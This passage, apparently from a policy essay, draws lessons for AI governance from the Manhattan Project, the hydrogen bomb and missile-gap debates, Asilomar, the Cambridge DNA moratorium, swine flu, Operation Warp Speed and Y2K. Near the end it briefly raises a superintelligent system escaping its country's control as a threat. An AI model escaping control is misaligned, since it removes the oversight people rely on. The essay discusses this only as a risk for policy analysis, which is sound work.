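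The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, and the Allies knew little about his work. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash program. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) explains that Albert Speer, who ran arms production, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The American effort was just starting to grow, and it continued at full speed even though Germany had dropped out of the race.

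By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Almost nobody in Congress knew what the money was for. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explained in a memo that the money came from general funds for the Army's engineers and for "Expediting Production". Officials mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret, off-the-record sessions. According to the podcast episode *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), officials let seven lawmakers in on the secret. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and by then Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years.

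Officials had good reason to hide a weapon from an enemy in wartime, and more than 500 members of Congress could hardly have kept it secret. Even inside the project, security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014). But because of the secrecy, only a small group could ask whether the project should continue once the reason for it disappeared.

The reason for urgency, fear of a German bomb, disappeared in November 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had sent the Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, behind the advancing armies to find out what Germany had built. The team seized papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that the Germans had not built a bomb and would probably not get one soon. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* quotes his finding,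 which came eight months before the first American test.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left in December 1944 because he no longer saw any purpose in staying. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls Groves saying over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the theory would work. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate there.

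By April 1945, Germany was no longer the official justification for the bomb. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves (1945) wrote that the weapon should help win "the present war" sooner and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, thinks the goal shifted gradually from deterring a German bomb to using an American one first. Scientists who had joined for the earlier purpose, such as Szilard, then seemed to be the ones who had changed their minds.

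In May, Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed an Interim Committee of officials and science administrators to advise on the bomb. The committee included no sitting member of Congress. On June 1 it recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued in the Franck Report that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. The committee's scientific advisers replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

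Szilard then gathered 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Groves held the petition until August 1, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. Hiding the project's spending from legislators had also created a motive to show them a result. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that spring that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

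A better-informed Congress might well have made the same choice. The war with Japan was still killing people on a vast scale, and 85% of Americans approved of the bombing in an August 1945 Gallup poll. The discovery that Germany had stopped work on a bomb also does not weaken the case for starting the project in 1942, because officials could not have known that then. By late 1944 they knew, and the urgency that had justified the secrecy was no longer the reason for the work. Einstein said he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known the Germans would fail.

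### Ten months over the Atomic Energy Act

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. The Interim Committee had a bill ready that would have created a commission of nine part-time members and a powerful administrator, allowed serving military officers to hold any of these posts, and set long prison terms for security breaches. Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

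May held one day of hearings, on October 9. Groves and two leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive reports that some of the best-known physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, but that many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project had enriched uranium, did not. They feared the Army would keep running their research. They formed associations, went to Washington and explained nuclear physics to anyone in Congress who would listen. May reopened the hearings for one more day, but the campaign had already made the bill controversial.

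A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat, held months of hearings and wrote a different bill. Truman switched his support to that bill and signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

The ten months of debate produced two large gains. The first was a commission of five full-time civilians, whom the Senate had to confirm. The second was a joint committee of Congress with a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed", so legislators would no longer have to learn about atomic weapons from newspapers.

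The delay hurt the weapons program. Scientists left the laboratories while their future was uncertain, and when the commission took over in 1947 it found hardly any bombs ready to use. But no other country had the bomb until August 1949, so the United States had time for the delay, and the supporters of the May–Johnson bill had been wrong to treat an administrative problem as a military one.

The final act favored secrecy over openness. McMahon's early draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information, but the final version replaced it with one on "control". The act made almost all information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone thought of it unless the commission released it. It also allowed the death penalty for passing such data with intent to injure the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada,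 which broke in February 1946 while the committee was at work, was a major reason for the shift toward secrecy.

Some earlier secrets also distorted the debate over the act. Congress had a real debate, but officials had chosen which facts it could consider. The act stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain, although Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill full cooperation in a secret agreement at Quebec in 1943. McMahon didn't know of the agreement when he wrote the bill. He later said that if his committee had seen it, the act would not have included the restriction.

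### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Some officials and scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission bomb to set off nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as a fission bomb alone.

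The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. At the end of October the eight members present unanimously advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Six of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but would have had the United States hold back only if other countries pledged to do the same. The members also asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon for a public statement of policy.

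The government did not do so, and the debate stayed within a small circle of officials, scientists and legislators. The new joint committee of Congress took part, but McMahon, now its chairman, pressed Truman to build the bomb. Most of the public first heard of it by accident, when Senator Johnson, the co-sponsor of the 1945 bill, mentioned it on television in November. People then knew that there might be a superbomb, but not why the government's scientific advisers opposed it.

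On January 31, 1950, three officials met Truman for seven minutes to give him their recommendation. One of them, David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, had doubts and wanted to explain them. According to Lilienthal's journal, Truman said they could have re-examined the matter quietly if not for Johnson's remark, but that there was now so much excitement that he had no real alternative.

Nobody then knew how to build the weapon. Teller had been promoting a design that would not have worked, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable one until early 1951. The United States tested the new design on November 1, 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got some of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

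Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States would have lost very little by waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb. He estimated that if it had waited until the Soviet test of 1953, it could still have had the bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or not long after. Meanwhile, it had a large stock of fission bombs, including a design tested in 1952 that was about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so the Soviets could not have used a short lead to win a war.

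The usual objection comes from Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity and gone ahead anyway. Soviet work on fusion weapons had begun before Truman's decision, which supports him. But York argued that the United States would have been safe even if the Soviets had gone ahead. His estimate assumes that the Americans would have found the right design as quickly after a late start, which nobody can verify.

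The administration had one more chance to wait in 1952, when Bush asked it to postpone the first test, which was due three days before a presidential election. The next president could then decide whether to go ahead, and perhaps seek a ban on such tests first. A ban would have been easy to monitor, because neither country could hide an explosion that size. The administration went ahead on schedule, and the weapon had already been shown to work when Dwight Eisenhower won the election.

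Dissent also became riskier for scientists who advised the government. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after proceedings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. The commissioners said they based their decision on his character and associations, but later advisers could see that he had lost his clearance after advising the government to wait.

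### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash program. They had little evidence for the number. In a chapter of *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of documents and essays, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the estimate to an earlier mistake.

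Air Force analysts had predicted that the Soviets would build about 500 long-range bombers. They assumed a Moscow factory was producing the planes in batches of ten, as it would need to if the Soviets wanted to attack every important American target. CIA economists looked at the tail numbers and found planes ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 25 to 29, which meant the factory was making them in batches of five. When the bomber estimate proved wrong, the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

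The agencies issued a more detailed forecast in February 1960. Two CIA analysts, whose account Bird and Bird reprint, later compared it with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

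The main forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Army and Navy intelligence, working from the same data, expected about 50 missiles by then. Others discounted their view because the two services competed with the Air Force for money and would gain if the threat looked smaller. The suspicion was fair, but the Air Force and its suppliers had just as strong an interest in making the threat look larger. The man who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was hiding Soviet missile tests worked for the company that made the Atlas missile.

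Symington and most of his Democratic colleagues heard mainly the Air Force's figures. They did not know how the bomber estimate had failed, how far the agencies disagreed, or that U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956. Eisenhower knew all this and doubted that there was a gap, but he would not reveal the flights to support his view. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap in 1960. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, did not know that some agencies predicted only 50 Soviet missiles. They tested their conclusions against a force of 150 to 250, which they considered a cautious estimate.

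Satellites settled the question, starting with the first successful one in August 1960, which brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) shows that in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still argued for about 50. Daniel Ellsberg, then a RAND analyst, remembered this estimate as exactly four missiles, and both the Bulletin and *Are you really in a race?* repeat his figure, but analysts established only later that the true number was four. The Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe, so the danger to America's allies was real.

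The American build-up went on. In spring 1961 Kennedy had asked for ten more Polaris submarines and 150 more Minuteman missiles, according to Time's *Defense*. That September, with the new estimate in hand, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recommended another 150 Minutemen and six submarines in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The country ended up with 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. In private, McNamara told Kennedy that the missile gap had been a harmful "myth". Kennedy secretly recorded the conversation, which appears in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

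Some of this build-up made sense even without a missile gap, since missiles on submarines could survive a surprise attack and so reduced the need for a hasty response. But by 1964, one argument for adding more weapons was that people expected it. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon recommended cuts and listed the objections he expected, including that Congress and the public might not accept a military budget with no further increase in strategic weapons.

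The president did not bypass Congress, which voted for these missiles every year. Legislators debated and approved a response to a threat that did not exist, much as the British Parliament did over Iraq in 2003. The agencies, having overestimated the Soviet threat, later underestimated it. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that their forecasts in the 1960s failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles. By then the Soviets were partly responding to the build-up that the missile gap had helped to justify.

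### How the president came to decide alone

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack began as a restraint on the armed forces. The order for Hiroshima let commanders drop further bombs as they became ready. On August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman forbade anyone to use another bomb without his express approval. He told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people.

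The Atomic Energy Act then put the weapons under civilian control and let the president direct their transfer to the military. In 1948 a National Security Council policy confirmed that the president would decide when to use them. These measures kept generals from starting a nuclear war, but Congress never held a separate debate on whether the president alone should be able to start one.

Missiles added a new reason to let the president alone decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A bomber took hours to arrive, but an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. After officers have detected a launch and reached the president, he may have ten minutes or less to decide whether to fire American missiles before incoming ones destroy them. Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval if an attack cut off communications. Today a president must prove his identity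 when ordering a launch, but he does not need the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or anyone else.

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the Constitution. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so that many people have to hear the reasons and put their names to the decision. She adds that an ordinary war also needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse to fight, whereas a nuclear war needs very few. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942, and Scarry thinks that presidents with nuclear weapons got used to doing without Congress. She wants to eliminate the weapons because she doesn't believe that any procedure could make them compatible with consent.

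Her history is open to question, since presidents have also fought conventional wars without declarations, starting with Korea, and Congress has authorized several by other means. The main objection to her argument is that requiring a vote would weaken deterrence. If Congress had to vote before the United States could retaliate, an enemy might hope to destroy Washington first. On this view, nobody has a reason to attack if a quick response is certain, and only one person can decide in ten minutes.

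The flight time of incoming missiles sets a physical deadline, which is an unusually strong reason to leave a legislature out of the decision to retaliate. But it doesn't justify much of the power presidents hold, including the power to use nuclear weapons first, at a time they choose. In 2016 Ted Lieu, later a sponsor of the AI kill switch bill, and Senator Edward Markey proposed requiring a declaration of war for first use. Opponents answered that the threat of first use protects allies from invasion, and that a public debate would warn the enemy. Even retaliation is less urgent than it looks, because submarines at sea would survive an attack and a president could wait hours before using them. The president's authority is still as broad as it was before the missile gap disappeared in 1961 and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

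### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case most resembles AI in how people came to believe they were in a race. In the 1950s, the agency with the most to gain from a large Soviet force supplied most of the evidence for one, and secrecy kept its critics from seeing how weak that evidence was. Outsiders today similarly depend on AI companies for evidence.

*Are you really in a race?* also finds a similar mood at RAND and among today's AI experts. Ellsberg and a RAND colleague, both in their twenties, declined to join its generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live to collect it. They worked up to seventy hours a week, believing they understood the danger better than Congress or the president did. They were sincere, very able and had access to secret information, but they were wrong to think they were in a race. The essay recommends that experts who fear a rival's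 AI project first make sure that it exists.

Verifying a rival's capabilities may be harder with AI than it was with missiles in 1961. A satellite can photograph a launch site, but a data center looks much the same from above whatever its owner is training. The Bulletin cites engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake advances in AI and so lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't work.

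The government paid for the atomic bomb, so if Congress had known about the project, it could have ended it by refusing the money. Private investors pay for most AI development, so legislators lack that control unless they pass a law. However, outsiders can examine AI more easily. More than a billion people use it, and independent researchers test the released models every day, while nobody outside the Manhattan Project could test its work. An AI laboratory can keep its newest model secret for some months, but it usually has to show customers something eventually.

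Restraint also requires giving up more when a technology has commercial uses. A country that gave up the hydrogen bomb lost little besides a weapon, whereas a limit on AI could also delay medicines and useful software. Nuclear weapons also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. Advanced chips are scarce enough to track too, but companies use the same chips for many harmless purposes.

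The greatest difference is the source of the danger. An American official in 1944 could regard a German bomb as the threat and an American bomb as protection against it. With superintelligence, the danger may come from a country's own system escaping control. *The Manhattan Trap* describes great-power war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home as successive barriers that a country would have to get past to win.

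In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not, because the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the Manhattan Project's first test proved them right. A few physicists settled the matter in secret for everyone on Earth, but they had well-understood equations, which nobody has for predicting whether a superintelligent system would stay under control.

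## What happened in biology and public health when time seemed short?

In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the experiment. He and his colleagues later made their fears public and halted some of their own research, whereas Manhattan Project physicists had settled in secret whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

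### The halt of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making what they called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a bacterium with genes from another organism could spread disease. In July 1974 a committee that the biochemist Paul Berg had formed for the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The halt was voluntary and meant to last until an international meeting could discuss the risks.

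That meeting ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes it day by day. Berg chose the final list of about 150 guests, nearly all of them molecular biologists and about 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended. Four lawyers also attended, and one of them wrote the most revealing account of the meeting.

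In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, Dworkin (1978) recalled three days of slides and technical questions. When somebody asked about public policy, the organizers ignored the question or ruled it out of order until Wednesday night, when three of the lawyers had 20 minutes each. Nobody raised the question of whether this research should be done at all. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), said the organizers also left out the genetic alteration of human beings and possible abuses of the technique. Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that scientists must not make these decisions "without public participation". The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

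On the last morning the organizers handed out a 2,500-word statement they had written overnight and asked the participants to approve it by noon. Dworkin could not write down the amendments as fast as people read them out. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg complained of being "railroaded", and another scientist protested that he could not support wording he hadn't seen. Only four or five people voted against the statement. It ended the halt but set stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The next day a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

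Critics have long said that the scientists held the conference to keep legislators out. Dworkin heard speakers repeat that it was crucial to avoid outside control, and Lederberg warned that detailed recommendations might turn into legislation. When the lawyers explained that an injured person could sue them, the scientists became more determined to finish the job themselves. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this kind of self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

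Still, people who only wanted to avoid regulation would hardly have told the world that their work might be dangerous. The organizers also left Congress free to pass a law, whatever the conference agreed. According to Dworkin, they had invited their fiercest opponents and gained nothing personally by raising the alarm. But he objected that scientists who set rules for scientists cannot answer the charge of a conflict of interest, even when it is false.

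The conference did not keep politicians away at first, if that was its purpose. Time's *Doomsday* describes the scare headlines that followed and the hearings Senator Edward Kennedy held two months later. Kennedy then sponsored a bill for a federal commission to regulate the research. It died in a House committee, partly because of a feud between two chairmen, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015). New York's governor vetoed a restrictive state bill in 1977. Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, so the NIH rules did not bind private companies that took no federal money.

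### Seven months in Cambridge

In February 1976, Harvard placed a classified notice in a Cambridge newspaper about a meeting on renovating some laboratory space. The notice did not mention that the university wanted the space for recombinant DNA research. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, a local weekly put their objections on its cover, and the article reached the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard.

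The city council held two crowded hearings, on June 23 and July 7. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* describes a protester's sign that read "No recombination without representation!" At the second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked for a review board to study the danger.

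Many people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research. The city manager, James Sullivan, told the council in a letter that he had rejected this because it would set the members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead named nine lay residents and gave them two months, James Cramer reported in the *Harvard Crimson*. According to Cambridge Day, the eight who served included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for about four months and, like a jury, heard arguments from both sides.

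In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH's rules, with some additions such as monitoring laboratory workers' health. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). It made the recommendations law on February 7 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*) and banned experiments at the highest level of containment.

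Cambridge delayed the riskier experiments for seven months, about as long as the scientists' own halt before Asilomar. Some Harvard biologists waited longer or borrowed lab space elsewhere because their new laboratory was not finished. David Baltimore of MIT complained that the city still forbade work that the NIH allowed.

The danger turned out to be small. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and nobody has since linked a public health crisis to the technique. The seven-month pause therefore probably prevented no disease, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1976. The board also gave residents a reason to accept the research that the scientists could not have given them, because its members, as they pointed out, had no stake in whether a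 university lost a grant.

The delay did not drive the industry away either. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one executive preferred Cambridge despite the city's stricter rules because "the battle" there was over and neighboring towns were uncertain. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and faced 200 worried residents and a possible ban on the work. It ended up in Cambridge, where about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. The main attraction was surely Harvard and MIT, as Biogen's internal documents show, but the companies also wanted rules that would not change after they had built a laboratory.

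### Two weeks over swine flu

In 1976 the federal government prepared to vaccinate the whole country against a new influenza virus, which had spread in January and February among recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey Army base with about 19,000 people. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006) explain in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* that the virus caused alarm because it was of the same broad type as the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and many experts believed that pandemics came in cycles. Richard Krause, who had just become head of the government's infectious disease institute, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the virus infected about 200 young men, nearly all mildly, though one or two died.

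*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) is an account by David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976, and Donald Millar, who ran the program. On March 10 of that year, an expert committee advised the government to vaccinate the population, although one member wanted to make the vaccine and store it. On March 13, Sencer sent the health secretary a memo recommending the full program. President Gerald Ford announced it on March 24, alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed polio vaccines.

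The hurry had a practical cause. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. They were about to slaughter the roosters, as they did every year, and after that they could not have resumed production for months.

Ford went through Congress for the 1976 swine flu vaccination program. Four committees considered it, and Congress voted about $137 million for it. That summer the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits. Congress was in no rush to agree until several people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia died of a mysterious illness. Laboratory tests ruled out influenza within days, but Congress still passed the protection about a week later.

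Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors reported that some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess in 1976 at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies roughly 450 in all. Officials suspended the program on December 16. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne acknowledges in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that the virus had never appeared outside Fort Dix, but he still defends having urged immediate vaccination.

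The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February 1977 and asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) did not blame the government for preparing, but its chapter *Reflections* argues that by putting two decisions with very different deadlines in one memo, Sencer got a quick answer to both. Because of the eggs, the government had to decide about manufacturing within two weeks. It had months to decide whether to inoculate the whole population, since the vaccine did not yet exist.

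The government also did not set a point at which it would reconsider. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist on the expert committee, had asked what evidence would make them change course, and he never got an answer. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested requiring an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, before mass vaccination could begin. Without one, Ford had no grounds for stopping in July. Months had passed without a new case, but his advisers could still tell him that a pandemic was possible.

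Officials were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. One committee member, Reuel Stallones, explained their thinking with a grid of four outcomes, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination program. In the grid, the only bad outcome was a pandemic without a program. The grid left out harm from the vaccine, so vaccination looked like the right choice however unlikely the pandemic was.

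An invented example shows why a numerical estimate of the chance of a pandemic would have helped. Suppose a pandemic would kill 10,000 more people if officials waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, and 100 deaths if 5% of those patients died. Vaccinating at once would then save lives on balance only if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%. Officials did not know about the syndrome in March, but they could have lowered their estimate of the chance each month that the virus did not appear, and compared it with whatever they had learned about the vaccine.

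Sencer and Millar still thought the government had been right. They feared that an outbreak would spread faster than anyone could organize vaccinations, and wrote that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to underreact. Some state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow. This argument supports making the vaccine and planning the clinics early, which the critics also wanted, but it gives less support for continuing to vaccinate healthy people in December against a virus that nobody had seen since February.

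### Operation Warp Speed

Covid was undoubtedly a danger in 2020, when it killed about 350,000 Americans. In May of that year, the US government set up Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments to speed up vaccine development, which had usually taken many years. Congress provided almost $10 billion for the program, partly through a relief law it had passed in March.

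*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that vaccine developers mostly followed traditional practices but did several steps at once. Companies ordinarily finish animal studies and a small human trial before starting a larger one, and wait for good results before paying for mass production. In 2020 the stages overlapped, and companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. GAO also noted that the government backed vaccines that worked in different ways, in case one approach failed.

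This required the government to take large financial risks. It agreed to buy doses of six vaccines. Three were authorized for use by the end of February 2021, and two were never authorized in the United States. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but officials could discard the doses before anyone received one. This was roughly the arrangement Neustadt and Fineberg had wanted in 1976, with production first and a separate decision about injections later.

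The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept that second decision and set its conditions in public. In June 2020 it announced that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, and that the trial had to be large enough to rule out a true effectiveness below 30%. In October it added, over White House objections, that companies should follow half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose before asking for emergency authorization. This condition made a vaccine before the November election almost impossible, and Trump called it a "political hit job".

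Pfizer and its partner BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people in their main trial, and Moderna enrolled about 30,000. Both trials began on July 27. Half of the volunteers received a placebo, and the companies waited for people to catch Covid. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group caught it and 8 in the vaccine group, which means the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Money could not have produced these results so quickly in a year with few infections, because the trials depended on enough volunteers being exposed to the virus.

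On December 10 the FDA's outside advisers discussed Pfizer's results in a public meeting and voted 17 to 4 in favor of its vaccine, with one abstention. The agency authorized the vaccine the next day. A week later the advisers endorsed Moderna's vaccine by 20 to 0, also with one abstention.

Even these trials were too small to find a side effect as rare as the one in 1976. At ten cases per million, the expected number among 22,000 vaccinated volunteers is 0.2. So the government kept monitoring for side effects after vaccination began, and in April 2021 it paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women, out of nearly seven million recipients, developed a dangerous kind of blood clot. Advisers met in public twice, and vaccination resumed after ten days with a warning. Officials in 1976 had also monitored side effects well, but because Ford had personally backed the program, any pause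 looked like an admission of failure.

Congress had also passed a law in 2005 that let the health secretary protect manufacturers from lawsuits during an emergency, so nobody had to improvise that protection during a scare.

The government signed some Warp Speed contracts under rules that exempted them from much of the usual scrutiny, and released them late and heavily redacted. It also planned vaccine manufacturing far better than vaccination. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) records that the partnership later dissolved and the health department took over its work.

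Russia saved time by skipping the review and approving its Sputnik V vaccine on August 11, 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before the main trial had begun. Later results suggested that the vaccine worked, though other scientists questioned the data. But many people did not trust it, and fewer than one in seven Russians were fully vaccinated by the end of June 2021, although supplies were good. Distrust of the government had many causes, and the early approval did not reduce it.

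### The year 2000 problem

Some emergencies are less uncertain. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so on January 1, 2000, they might treat "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down a machine. The deadline was fixed and known years ahead, and engineers could set a test system's clock forward to see whether it failed.

The main obstacle to faster repairs was legal. A company that knew how its products would behave was afraid to tell its customers, because it might be sued if it was wrong. Competitors that wanted to share fixes worried about antitrust law. In July 1998 the Clinton administration proposed a bill to address both problems. Congress passed it by October 1 as the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, and Clinton signed it on October 19.

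The act limited the use of companies' honest statements about readiness as evidence against them. It also temporarily exempted competitors from antitrust law when they worked together on the problem. The exemption ended in July 2001 and did not cover agreements to fix prices or output. In about three months, Congress did something close to what AI companies wanted in 2026, when Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The comparison is inexact because a pact to slow down AI might count as an agreement on output, which Congress had deliberately excluded.

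Very little went wrong on January 1, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. American businesses and government had spent roughly $100 billion, and consultants had profited from the fear. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that had done very little, such as Italy, also had few problems, as did small firms that had done very little. He thought most organizations could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

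The case for the spending is that engineers had seen important systems fail in tests, and some systems still failed in use. American spy satellites sent back unreadable data for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women. Countries that started late could also use repairs that others had already paid for. Both sides are probably right about different systems. Checking a bank or a power station made sense because its failure would hurt many people, but it made much less sense for a small shop to replace its computers.

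Superintelligence has no known arrival date, and nobody can test in advance what it will do. METR's tests come closest, but they measure what a model can do now, and forecasters disagree about how to extrapolate from the results.

### Where the saved time came from

Warp Speed and the year 2000 repairs were fast because people spent money and did many things at once, but the work still had to pass a test or be approved by someone who could refuse before it reached the public. The swine flu program was fast because Sencer combined a decision that could wait with one that could not. Officials reconsidered the program in June and July, but they had little to check it against because they had never spelled out the assumptions behind it. At Asilomar the scientists took their time over the science but saved time by leaving out most other questions and most other people. The arguments they left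 out were raised in Cambridge the next year.

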